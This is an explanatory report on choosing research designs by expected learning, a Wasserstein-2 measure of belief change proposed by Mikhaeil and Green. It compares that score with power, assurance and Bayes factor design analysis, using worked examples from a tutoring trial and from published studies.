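# Expected learning from a planned study: choosing a design by how far its results should shift beliefs

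## Beliefs before and after a study

Expected learning scores a planned study by how far its results should shift beliefs about an unknown quantity, averaged over the results the study might have. Statistician Jonas Mikhaeil and political scientist Donald Green, both at Columbia University, proposed in *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) that researchers could use the score to choose a design and funders could use it to choose among proposals. They offered it as an alternative to the usual practice of choosing a study's size by its chance of reaching statistical significance. The score uses Bayesian statistics, in which a researcher expresses beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when data arrive.

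### One update by hand

For example, in a two-arm trial of a tutoring programme, researchers assign n pupils at random to tutoring and another n to ordinary lessons, then compare the two groups' average test scores. They rescale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 among individual pupils, so an effect of 0.2 is a gain of one fifth of a standard deviation.

The prior is the probability distribution that describes the researchers' beliefs about the effect before the study starts. Suppose it is N(0.2, 0.2), a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. The second number is always the standard deviation in this report, though many textbooks put the variance there. Someone with this prior has a best guess of 0.2, and thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the effect is between 0 and 0.4 and a 16% chance that tutoring does harm.

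The likelihood gives the probability of the scores the researchers might see for each effect the programme might truly have. In this trial, only the difference between the two averages matters. An average of n scores has variance 1/n, so the difference between two independent averages has variance 2/n. The observed difference therefore varies around the true effect with a standard deviation of √(2/n), called its standard error. With 50 pupils per arm, the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2.

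Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possible effect by the likelihood of the data under that effect, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, describes beliefs after the study. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines these standard terms in much the same way.

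With a normal prior and normal data the arithmetic is short, because the product of two bell curves is a third bell curve. Each curve has a precision, which is one divided by its variance, and the precisions add. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, reads the formula for the new mean as a weighted average of the old mean and the data, with precision standing for the confidence one has in each:

posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + data precision × observed difference) ÷ (prior precision + data precision)

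posterior standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(prior precision + data precision)

The prior in the tutoring trial is N(0.2, 0.2), which has precision 1/0.2² = 25. The data have precision n/2, which is also 25 when n = 50. Suppose the tutored pupils score 0.5 higher on average. The posterior mean is then (25 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.5)/50 = 0.35, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√50 = 0.141, and the chance of harm drops from 16% to under 1%. If the two groups had scored the same, the posterior would have been N(0.1, 0.141), with a 24% chance of harm.

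The data's share of the weight is n/(n + 50), so this prior has the same weight as a trial with 50 pupils per arm. The posterior standard deviation was 0.141 in both cases. It depends on n but not on the pupils' results, so the researchers can calculate it before they recruit anybody.

The normal model has that convenience, but Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior variance* that in some other common models surprising data can leave a person less certain than before. Suppose a road engineer's beliefs about the yearly rate of accidents at a junction follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. If five accidents happen in the first year, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 1.5. A year with no accidents would have cut the variance to 0.25.

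### Forecasting the data

A planner has no data to update on yet, but the prior and the likelihood together imply a forecast of the data, called the prior predictive distribution. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, part of the manual for the widely used Bayesian software package Stan, describes how to simulate from this distribution by drawing a value of the unknown quantity from the prior and then drawing a dataset given that value.

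For the tutoring trial with n = 50, a computer first draws a true effect from N(0.2, 0.2). Say it gets 0.31. It then draws an observed difference from N(0.31, 0.2), and say that comes out at 0.12. The planner keeps the 0.12, which is the kind of thing a trial could show, and discards the 0.31, which no trial reveals. After many thousands of repetitions the kept numbers trace out the prior predictive distribution. In symbols, with θ for the effect and y for the data,

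p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The factor p(θ) is the prior. Mikhaeil and Green omit it when they first print this integral, evidently by mistake, since they include it in a later version of the formula.

When the prior and the sampling error are both normal, simulation is unnecessary because their variances add: 0.04 for uncertainty about the effect and 0.04 for sampling error. The observed difference has the prior predictive distribution N(0.2, 0.283), and 95% of it lies between −0.35 and 0.75. A planner who assumed the effect was exactly 0.2 would forecast a narrower range, from −0.19 to 0.59. The extra width matters because results far from 0.2 move beliefs most.

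The forecast is also a check on the prior. The Stan manual describes a model of football scores with a very wide prior on each team's scoring rate, the kind of prior modellers often choose because it looks neutral. Nineteen of the first twenty simulated matches ended with a margin of more than a hundred goals, which nobody who follows football would believe. Likewise, in the tutoring trial, a researcher who considers a difference of 0.75 absurd should narrow the prior.

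### Why the average posterior is the prior

Updating on each simulated dataset gives a collection of posteriors, and intuition about that collection tends to be wrong. Bayesian Spectacles' blog post *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* gives an example. A person's beliefs about the success rate of some process follow a beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetric hump centred on one half, and the person is going to see two more trials. The expected posterior is the same as the prior, beta(2, 2), but most of the author's fellow Bayesians got it wrong. The tempting reasoning is that the average outcome is one success and one failure, which leads to a beta(3, 3) distribution, so the expected posterior must be beta(3, 3), which is narrower than the prior.

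With a beta(2, 2) prior and two planned observations, the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the prior. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) work through this case in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. Two successes have probability 3/10 and lead to beta(4, 2), one success and one failure have probability 4/10 and lead to beta(3, 3), and two failures have probability 3/10 and lead to beta(2, 4).

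The proof takes one line. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an effect given some dataset, times the probability of that dataset, equals the prior probability of the effect times the likelihood of the dataset. Sum over every possible dataset:

Σ p(θ | y) p(y) = p(θ) Σ p(y | θ) = p(θ).

The last step holds because some dataset must occur whatever the effect, so the likelihoods sum to one. Informally, someone who expected to end up more confident in the programme on average would already have grounds for more confidence, and should revise the prior now.

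Probabilists call a sequence of beliefs that follows this rule a martingale, the term for a player's fortune in a fair game. The LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses its title as the name for the rule and emphasizes that a likely small shift one way has to balance an unlikely large shift the other way. In an example from Metodiev and colleagues, someone starts at even odds between a coin being fair and the alternative that its bias could be anything, then sees five heads in a row. The probability of the alternative rises to 0.84. A sixth head has probability 0.80 and would raise it to 0.90, while a tail has probability 0.20 and would lower it to 0.60. The next shift will probably be upward, but the expected shift is zero because the 0.80 chance of gaining 0.06 cancels the 0.20 chance of losing 0.24.

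The phrase "expected change in belief" is ambiguous. The average of the changes with their signs attached is zero for every study, so it can't help in choosing between studies. Expected learning instead averages the *size* of the changes, which gives a positive number for any study whose results could move the mean.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that for someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected squared movement of the mean equals the expected fall in variance. This is because the prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means, which average to the prior mean (the martingale property). In the tutoring trial with n = 50, the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The posterior mean, as predicted before the trial, therefore has a variance of 0.02 around 0.2, or a standard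 deviation of 0.141. Its average absolute shift is 0.113.

The equality also holds in models where a surprising result can raise uncertainty. Five accidents would raise the road engineer's variance, but averaged over all the accident counts the engineer thinks possible, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. This drop of 0.5 equals the expected squared movement of the mean.

The quantities for three sizes of the tutoring trial are these:

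| Pupils per arm | Standard error | Weight on the data | Posterior standard deviation | Average absolute shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.447 | 17% | 0.183 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 50% | 0.141 | 0.113 |
| 200 | 0.100 | 80% | 0.089 | 0.143 |

Even a trial of unlimited size would shift the mean by only 0.16 on average, because the spread of possible shifts cannot exceed the spread of the prior. A planner with a narrow prior will therefore expect any study to shift the mean little.

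The table also shows why the average dataset is a poor substitute for the whole forecast. The average result of the 50-pupil trial is a difference of 0.2, and updating on that result alone would leave the mean unchanged. The 0.113 comes entirely from results above or below 0.2.

One assumption behind all of this is that the same prior is used to forecast the data and to update on them. Statisticians often separate the two. The FDA guidance distinguishes a design prior, from which planners draw the simulated effects, from an analysis prior, which they update on the simulated data. If a sceptic forecasts with N(0, 0.2) while everybody else updates from N(0.2, 0.2), the sceptic expects the 50-pupil trial to pull the others' mean down from 0.2 to 0.1. The sceptic can expect a shift in a known direction without breaking any rule, because the prediction is about other people's beliefs.

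The other condition is that people update by Bayes' rule, and the evidence on this is mixed. Augenblick and Rabin examined geopolitical forecasts by more than three thousand people and found that beliefs moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports experiments in which participants read too much into weak signals and too little into strong ones. If readers of research do the same, small studies will shift their beliefs more than the table implies and large studies less, though this is a long extrapolation from a laboratory task. Expected learning is therefore best taken as a calculation of how far beliefs ought to move.

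### The design question

The researchers must choose n before they have any test scores, and a funder may have to choose between their trial and a very different one. Since every extra pupil costs money, what should they try to make large?

Most researchers plan a study around power, recruiting enough pupils to have a high chance, by convention 80% or 90%, of a statistically significant result if the effect has some stated size. Mikhaeil and Green propose choosing a design by how far its results should move beliefs on average. They measure this with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which counts changes in both the centre and the spread of beliefs. Older Bayesian methods score a study by how much uncertainty it should remove, using either the expected information gain or the precision of the posterior. Decision theorists value a trial by how much its data should improve the outcome of a particular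 decision, such as whether a school district should pay for the tutoring.

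## Choosing sample size by power and significance

Researchers who choose a sample size for power start from the statistical test they plan to run. They decide what rate of false positives they can tolerate and the smallest effect they want to detect, and a formula gives the number of participants.

### From error rates to 393 pupils per arm

The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below a significance level they chose beforehand, usually 5%. At that level, if tutoring does nothing, the trial has a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding harm.

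Power, the chance of a significant result, depends on the size of the true effect. The 50-pupil trial has 17% power if the true effect is 0.2 and 52% if it is 0.4. The first misconception that the Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful Myths* discusses is that a study has a single power.

A planner therefore has to specify an effect size, and the textbook choice is the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest benefit that would matter in practice. If the school district would not pay for tutoring that raised scores by less than 0.2, the smallest effect of interest is 0.2.

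The observed difference has a standard error of √(2/n), and it is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is δ, the observed difference has an 80% chance of landing above the point 0.84 standard errors below δ. For 80% power, that point has to sit exactly on the significance threshold, so δ = (1.96 + 0.84)√(2/n). Rearranging gives a formula that Pawel and Held (2024), in *Closed-Form Power and Sample Size Calculations for Bayes Factors*, describe as widely used:

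n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

For δ = 0.2 this gives 393 pupils per arm, or 786 in all. (The rounded constants above give 392, but the unrounded ones give 392.4, which planners round up.) Raising power to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which gives 526 per arm. Because the formula squares δ, a district that cared about gains of 0.1 would need 1,570 per arm at 80% power.

### The case for fixing error rates

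The false positive rate of a significance test doesn't depend on what anyone believed before the trial. If a regulator demands significance at the one-sided 2.5% level, no more than one useless drug in forty will pass a given trial in the long run, however optimistic their sponsors are. If the regulator instead took a posterior probability at face value, the false positive rate would depend on the prior, and the sponsor who wrote the prior may have a lot of money at stake.

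The power guarantee is nearly as robust. Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* that the chance of significance rises with the true effect, so a trial with 80% power at the smallest effect of interest has at least 80% power at every larger one. The planner doesn't need to judge which effects are likely. The smallest effect of interest reflects what people care about, so a sceptic and an enthusiast can agree on it even if they disagree about whether tutoring works.

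Writing the sample size and the test into a protocol also keeps researchers from stopping early on a lucky streak or loosening the criterion for success afterwards. This matters for Bayesian analyses too. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulated experimenters who start from a flat prior and stop as soon as the posterior probability of benefit is high enough. These experimenters had as many false positives as those who test repeatedly until a result is significant.

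Finally, some institutions, such as drug regulators, have to say yes or no. A threshold agreed in advance gives the regulator and the applicant a definite standard to plan around. Similarly, according to *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024), grant-giving organisations require 80% power because they want to support projects that will miss an effect only when it is small.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, argues that this method still relies on prior beliefs, because planners take the outcome's variance and the target effect from earlier studies or expert judgement without writing them down as uncertain. If a planner uses the smallest effect of interest as the target, only the variance is a guess about the world. But many planners don't do this. Kunzmann and colleagues note that when the smallest relevant effect would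 require an impossibly large trial, some trialists start from the sample they can afford and work back to an effect size that gives the required power.

### What the target leaves out

Power measures only the chance of a significant result, so it leaves out what a study can teach when its result is not significant. Suppose the 393-pupil trial and the 50-pupil trial both find a difference of exactly zero, so neither result is significant. In the larger trial, the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.14 to 0.14, and the district learns that tutoring probably does not deliver the 0.2 it wanted. In the smaller trial, the interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39, which leaves the question open.

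*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a result "inconclusive" only when its interval includes both no effect and the smallest important effect. It cites a 1978 review by Freiman and colleagues of 71 trials with negative results, only 6% of which had a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement.

The formula also leaves out existing knowledge, so it gives 393 whether nobody has tested tutoring before or twenty teams have. A trial of that size would get 89% of the weight in the posterior mean for someone with the prior N(0.2, 0.2), but only 7% for someone whose reading of earlier trials had already narrowed the prior to N(0.2, 0.02). In the second case, the money would be better spent elsewhere.

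A significance threshold also separates results that should shift beliefs by almost the same amount. In the 393-pupil trial, an observed difference of 0.145 is significant (p = 0.042) and one of 0.135 is not (p = 0.058), but they move the mean of the N(0.2, 0.2) prior to 0.151 and 0.142, respectively. A funder who insists on 80% power would reject the 50-pupil trial, even though it would halve the variance of that prior. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) recommended that researchers stop using power as a measure of a study's strength, because its definition makes statistical significance the goal of research.

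Defenders of power can reasonably reply that papers report estimates and intervals, not just whether a result is significant, and that a trial with enough power has a usefully narrow interval. With 80% power for δ, the interval extends 1.96/2.80 of δ, or 0.7δ, either side of the estimate. If tutoring truly has no effect, the 393-pupil trial therefore has an 80% chance of producing an interval that lies wholly below 0.2. A planner who uses the formula to detect an effect also gets a good chance of an informative null result if there is no effect.

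This reply works for a trial that meets the target at the smallest effect of interest. It is less useful to a researcher who is studying a rare disease or has a small budget and must choose among designs that all fall short of the target, and it does not account for existing knowledge. If readers will use the interval, a planner could also plan for its width directly. *The Win Ratio at the Design Stage of Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends this for the many studies that do not feed directly into a decision.

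### The power that published studies achieve

The 80% power stated in a protocol is planned power, the chance of a significant result if the effect is the size the planner assumed. Actual power, the chance of a significant result given the true effect size, is usually far lower.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, estimated it for 23,747 randomised trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews. Nobody knows the true effect in any one of these trials. But each estimate divided by its standard error equals the true effect divided by that standard error, plus random noise of a known size. By fitting the distribution of these ratios across all the trials and removing the noise, they recovered the distribution of the true ratios, and power follows from those. Median power was 13% and mean power 28%, and about 88% of the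 trials had less than 80%.

Figures from other fields are similar or only somewhat better. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, collected over 16,000 hypothesis tests from about 2,000 articles and found a median power of about 10%, with one test in ten reaching 80%. They also surveyed political methodologists, most of whom greatly overestimated the field's power. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices in Psychological Research* reports that Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos estimated median power in psychology at about 36%, with 8% of studies adequately powered.

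As van Zwet and colleagues stress, a trial can have 90% power for the benefit its doctors hoped for and very little for the benefit the drug really has, so low power figures don't show that all these researchers miscalculated. Most of the low figures in medicine may simply mean that good treatments are hard to find. *With Low Power Comes Low Credibility?* suggests that critics often complain of low power because they suspect questionable research practices, and that they would do better to state this suspicion openly.

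When power is low, significant results tend to overstate the true effect. In the 50-pupil trial, a difference has to exceed 0.39 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.2, any significant benefit will be at least about twice the true effect. In the Cochrane data, van Zwet and colleagues found that a result just past the 5% threshold typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

Such results also replicate badly. Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* that a finding with p = 0.05 has a 10% to 25% chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size, depending on the field (experimental economics, psychology or experimental social science). For randomised trials in a larger collection of economics papers, the chance was 34%. Their method predicted the outcomes of replication projects more accurately than prediction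 markets had. In their model, publication bias can't explain the low figures, because journals' preference for small p-values changes how many findings appear at each p-value but not the mix of true effects behind findings with a given p-value.

Vu and Faridani also calculated how a replication should change beliefs. After a finding with p = 0.05 in experimental economics, the probability that the true effect is close to zero is 0.16. A significant replication lowers it to 0.02, while a non-significant one raises it only to 0.21. These outcomes have probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.75, so the average stays at 0.16, as the martingale property requires. Learning only that a study of that size was not significant therefore changes beliefs little, though its estimate may change them more.

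### Averaging power over a prior

Planners who are unsure of the true effect can average power over their prior instead of calculating it for a single effect size. Many statisticians call this average "assurance". If a planner knows only that a trial resembles the others in the Cochrane database, its assurance is 28%, the mean power of those trials.

In the tutoring trial, the observed difference has the prior predictive distribution N(0.2, √(0.04 + 2/n)), and assurance is the probability that this difference exceeds 1.96√(2/n). With n = 393 pupils per arm, assurance is 61%, compared with a power of 80% at an effect of exactly 0.2. Assurance is lower because the prior includes many effects smaller than 0.2, which lower the average power more than the larger effects raise it.

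Assurance also cannot exceed the prior probability of a benefit, which is 84% here, because even a trial of unlimited size would find a significant benefit only if there was one. An assurance of 80% needs about 7,900 pupils per arm, and 90% is impossible. The conventional targets for power make little sense here, because the shortfall comes mostly from the chance that tutoring has no benefit, which recruiting more pupils cannot change.

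Kunzmann and colleagues found that writers use the same few names for different quantities. The version above, which O'Hagan and Stevens named assurance in 2001, counts every significant finding of benefit, including false positives and effects too small to matter. A stricter version counts a success only if the result is significant and the effect is relevant. Another, which Kunzmann and colleagues call expected power, averages power over the relevant effects alone. They suggest that a company that wants to sell a drug might care about the first, while a regulator would want the stricter one.

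The choice has a large effect on sample size. The paper's worked example uses almost the same prior as the tutoring trial, a normal distribution with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2, cut off at −0.3 and 0.7. The smallest relevant effect in the example is 0.05. The example's single-arm trial is compared with historical results. Comparing two new groups with the same standard error takes twice as many people in each arm, so the last column doubles the paper's figures.

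| Target | One-arm trial | Tutoring trial, per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power at the smallest relevant effect | 3,140 | 6,280 |
| 90% chance, if the effect is relevant, that power is at least 80% | 834 | about 1,670 |
| 80% expected power, averaged over relevant effects | 218 | about 440 |
| 80% power at the median relevant effect | 120 | about 240 |
| 80% chance that the result is significant and the effect relevant | impossible | impossible |

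The last target is impossible because the prior gives a relevant effect a probability of only 0.78. (Kunzmann and colleagues print 0.86, which fits neither their prior nor their conclusion.)

They favour expected power, which in this example leaves a one-in-five chance that the trial's actual power is below 50%, given a relevant effect. Expected power can also require a smaller sample when the planner is less certain, which is awkward in a rule for deciding how much to find out. This happens when the prior mean is small, because a vaguer prior then puts more weight on very large effects, which any trial would detect.

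### Counting strong evidence

Bayes factor design analysis counts convincing null results, which assurance does not, because it replaces the significance test with a measure that can favour either hypothesis. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. By convention, a ratio of 3 is substantial evidence and a ratio of 10 is strong evidence, while anything between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. The planner simulates many datasets from a design prior, calculates the Bayes factor for each, and counts how many reach the chosen ratio. If too few do, the planner increases n and repeats the simulation. Pawel and Held derived formulas that replace the simulation when the estimate is roughly normal.

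The 393-pupil trial can compare the hypothesis of no effect with the alternative that the effect follows N(0.2, 0.2). In Pawel and Held's formula, an observed difference above 0.15 or below −0.20 favours an effect by at least 3 to 1, which counts as substantial evidence. A difference between −0.10 and 0.05 favours no effect by at least 3 to 1. If tutoring does nothing, the trial has a 68% chance of giving substantial evidence for no effect, a 2% chance of giving it for an effect, and a 30% chance of being inconclusive. If the effect is drawn from N(0.2, 0.2), the chance of substantial evidence for an effect is 62%.

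Evidence for no effect builds up slowly, because a small true effect produces nearly the same data as none. The 50-pupil trial can't reach a ratio of 3 in favour of no effect, whatever its pupils score. If tutoring does nothing, the researchers would need about 800 pupils per arm, twice what the power formula gives, to have an 80% chance of reaching that ratio. A ratio of 10 is impossible with fewer than about 1,790 per arm.

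The method can also guarantee a limit on error rates. Schultzberg and Frånberg explain that if an experimenter stops and declares an effect only when the Bayes factor reaches 20, the chance of ever declaring an effect when none exists is at most 5%, even if the experimenter checks after every observation. A significance test checked repeatedly loses its guarantee unless the experimenter adjusts the threshold.

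The threshold remains, though, so a ratio of 2.9 counts for nothing while 3.1 counts in full. The ratio also depends on the prior that describes the alternative. Pawel and Held note that researchers often use their field's default prior, which need not represent what anyone believes about tutoring.

### What the US drug regulator accepts

Drug trials usually follow the standard defended above, which the FDA describes as a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5% across all the main outcomes, with power of 80% or 90%. Regulators have held Bayesian trials to similar standards. *An Economical Approach to Design Posterior Analyses* (Hagar and Stevens, 2024) cites FDA guidance from 2019 as requiring sponsors to assess a Bayesian design by its long-run error rates. To do this, sponsors simulate thousands of trials in which the drug has no effect and thousands in which it does, then count how often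 the posterior probability of benefit passes the threshold in each set.

The FDA's draft guidance of 12 January 2026 is more permissive, although it is not binding. A Bayesian trial can succeed if the posterior probability that the effect exceeds a value *a* is greater than a level *c*. Sponsors can justify *a* and *c* in several ways. They can choose them to keep the false positive rate at 2.5%. If the prior fairly summarizes existing evidence, they can instead interpret the posterior directly and ask whether, say, a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough. Or they can weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one.

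Calibrating the success threshold to a fixed false-positive rate can remove the prior's influence on the verdict. Suppose the researchers in the 393-pupil trial update from N(0.2, 0.2) and claim success when the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 97.5%. Because their prior favors a benefit, they will claim success 4.2% of the time even if tutoring does nothing. To lower that rate to 2.5%, they must raise the threshold to 98.5%. The trial then succeeds when the observed difference exceeds 0.14, the same cutoff as in the ordinary significance test. Ji reports a related objection from the statistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decision makers need the probability that the drug works, and that tying it to long-run error rates only causes confusion.

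The FDA suggests calibration mainly for complex adaptive designs and for priors that contain little information. If a trial borrows evidence from elsewhere, the sponsor can, with the FDA's agreement, design it without a target false positive rate. The sponsor then chooses a sample size that reaches a set level of "Bayesian power". This is assurance with a Bayesian success criterion, meaning the probability of meeting that criterion averaged over a prior. The FDA also asks for results under pessimistic design priors. One trial that borrowed evidence tested whether Rebyota, a faecal microbiota transplant, prevents *C. difficile* infection from recurring. Its main analysis formally included data from an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

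## Choosing a study by the expected shift in beliefs

Power, assurance and Bayes factor design analysis all count the simulated datasets that pass a threshold. Mikhaeil and Green instead propose scoring every simulated dataset by the distance between the beliefs people held before the study and the beliefs they should hold after seeing that dataset.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of beliefs

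The distance they recommend, Wasserstein-2 (W2), comes from the mathematics of moving material efficiently. If the prior is a heap of sand along a line, piled highest over the most plausible effects, the posterior is the shape the heap should take after the study. W2 is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance that the grains must move to form the new shape. It has the same units as the effect, so in the tutoring trial it is measured in standard deviations of test scores.

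On a line, the cheapest plan keeps the grains in order. The lowest 1% of the prior becomes the lowest 1% of the posterior, the next 1% becomes the next 1%, and so on. Write F⁻¹(t) for the value that has a fraction t of the prior below it, and G⁻¹(t) for the same thing in the posterior. Then

W2² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(t) − G⁻¹(t))² dt.

This simplifies when both distributions are normal. A grain that starts z standard deviations above the prior mean ends up z standard deviations above the posterior mean, so it travels (μ1 − μ0) + z(σ1 − σ0). Across all the grains z averages zero and z² averages one. Squaring the distance and averaging therefore gives

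W2 = √((μ1 − μ0)² + (σ1 − σ0)²),

where μ0 and σ0 are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and μ1 and σ1 those of the posterior.

Suppose the 50-pupil tutoring trial finds that tutored pupils score 0.5 higher. Beliefs move from N(0.2, 0.2) to N(0.35, 0.141), and W2 = √(0.15² + 0.059²) = 0.161. A difference of −0.1 would move the mean down to 0.05 and give the same W2, because it is just as far from the prior mean of 0.2. The p-values would differ, at 0.012 for 0.5 and 0.62 for −0.1, because a p-value depends on the result's distance from zero rather than from the prior mean.

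A result of exactly 0.2 would leave the mean unchanged, but W2 would still be 0.059 because the standard deviation would fall by 0.059. This is the smallest W2 any dataset can produce in the normal model.

Mikhaeil and Green illustrate the measure with four studies, each with the prior N(0, 10). The last two columns of this table give the estimate each study must have reported, calculated by working backwards through Bayes' rule, and its p-value in a test of no effect.

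| Posterior | Squared shift in mean | Squared change in standard deviation | W2 | Estimate (standard error) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(5, 5) | 25 | 25 | 7.1 | 6.7 (5.8) | 0.25 |
| N(5, 2.5) | 25 | 56.25 | 9.0 | 5.3 (2.6) | 0.04 |
| N(3, 5) | 9 | 25 | 5.8 | 4.0 (5.8) | 0.49 |
| N(0, 1) | 0 | 81 | 9.0 | 0.0 (1.0) | 1.00 |

The study that ends at N(5, 2.5) has a 95% posterior interval from 0.1 to 9.9, which just excludes zero, so a journal that published only significant results would accept it and reject the others. The study that ends at N(0, 1) found no effect, but it also scores 9.0, because people who had thought effects of 10 or −10 quite possible now know that the effect is probably between −2 and 2.

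Many distances between distributions would register both kinds of change. Mikhaeil and Green choose W2 because beliefs matter for the decisions people make with them, and a research community can't foresee those decisions. They use a theorem from the mathematician Cédric Villani, which says that if W2 between prior and posterior is small enough, the expected payoff of an action changes little, for any continuous payoff that grows no faster than the square of the effect. A study with a tiny W2 would therefore change few people's assessments of their options.

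With squared error as the loss, the guarantee has an exact form: the root-mean-square error that people should expect from any given guess at the effect can't change by more than W2. For example, someone who guesses 0.5 for the tutoring effect expects an error of 0.361 under the prior and 0.206 after the trial finds a difference of 0.5. The change of 0.154 is just within the limit of 0.161. A large W2 allows large changes in how people judge an action but doesn't guarantee them, and a particular school district may still make the same choice it would have made before the trial.

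### Learning from finished studies

The measure applies first to studies that have already reported results. One of Mikhaeil and Green's examples concerns the signs that American campaigns put on supporters' lawns. In *The Effects of Lawn Signs on Vote Outcomes*, Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with candidates for Congress, mayor and county commissioner and with a group campaigning against a candidate for governor, planting signs in randomly selected voting precincts. The pooled results suggest that signs raised the advertising candidates' vote share.

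Mikhaeil and Green updated one set of beliefs on the four experiments in turn, using the posterior from each as the prior for the next. They measured learning of 4.0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 percentage points of vote share. The first experiment produced far more learning than the others because beliefs were still vague before it. The results also varied between experiments, which helps explain why the third moved beliefs more than the second.

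These scores depend on the order of the experiments as well as their quality. If the last experiment had come first, it would have been scored against the vague prior, and its score would have been much higher than 0.3. A very vague prior can give almost any study a high score. A study that narrows N(0, 100) to N(0, 19) scores 81, while a better study that then narrows N(0, 19) to N(0, 3) scores only 16. Mikhaeil and Green say that few literatures have so little theory and evidence that anyone honestly holds a prior like N(0, 100). They suggest taking priors from a meta-analysis, a prediction market among experts, or a survey that rewards honest answers.

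Their other main example is a randomised trial, reported by Hainmueller and colleagues in 2023, that found no significant effect of citizenship on immigrants' incomes. Legal residents of New York City entered a lottery for vouchers that paid the fee for a citizenship application, and the researchers followed the finances of 1,454 of them for three years. About 36% would become citizens only if they won a voucher. Among these people, citizenship raised income by an estimated 0.074 standard deviations (standard error 0.121, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.31).

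Earlier studies had led many researchers to expect a substantial gain, although they worried that immigrants with higher incomes are more likely to apply for citizenship. Mikhaeil and Green first describe this belief as a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. After the trial, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.11. Each has fallen by 0.19, which gives a W2 of 0.27. The standard deviation would have fallen by 0.19 whatever the trial had found.

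Mikhaeil and Green then consider a reader who thinks that citizenship can't reduce anyone's income. This reader's prior is the part of N(0.2, 0.4) above zero. The posterior also stops at zero, so neither distribution is normal, and the general formula with F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ gives a W2 of 0.34. Removing the negative effects raises the prior mean to 0.40, above the other prior's 0.3, although they describe this as the more sceptical reading. The trial lowers the mean to 0.13. The null result scores well under both priors because each had a sizeable expected gain.

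W2 can also give a high score to a small study that introduces a better method. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (Mikhaeil, Green and Blei, 2025) uses W2 to trace early research on whether minimum wages reduce employment. That research includes a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared New Jersey, where the minimum wage had gone up, with neighbouring counties in Pennsylvania, where it had not. An ordinary meta-analysis of the studies from 1992 to 1994 gives Card and Krueger's a weight of 15%, the second lowest, but by W2 score it stands out as the most influential.

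That ranking rests partly on an assumption about what economists believed at the time. The calculation treats each method as having an unknown bias, whose standard deviation Mikhaeil and colleagues set at 0.3 for the earlier methods and only 0.05 for the comparison across the state border. When they raised the second figure, the study's score fell, and they conclude that another flawed study with the same surprising result would not have been especially influential. Historians of economics might well accept the assumption, but the score mostly restates it in numbers, so it isn't independent evidence that the method was better.

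### Scoring a study before it starts

A planned study has no result yet, so the planner forecasts the results and averages the score over them. Mikhaeil and Green's procedure has these steps:

1. Draw a true effect from the beliefs that will forecast the data.
2. Draw a dataset that the planned study could yield if that were the effect.
3. Update the prior on the dataset by Bayes' rule.
4. Measure W2 between the prior and the posterior.
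5. Repeat the first four steps many times.
6. Average the distances. The average is the study's expected learning.
7. Do the same for each rival design and compare the averages.

In the tutoring trial with 50 pupils per arm, a simulated difference of 0.12 gives the posterior N(0.16, 0.141). The mean has moved by 0.04 and the standard deviation by 0.059, so this run scores 0.071. A run with a simulated difference of 0.6 would score 0.208. The average score over many runs converges to 0.134.

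The beliefs used in step 1 can differ from the prior updated in step 3. Mikhaeil and Green let a funder forecast the data with a mixture of the research community's "consensus" prior and a dissenting expert's "pioneer" prior, but only the community's beliefs are updated. The tutoring trial uses the same prior, N(0.2, 0.2), for both steps.

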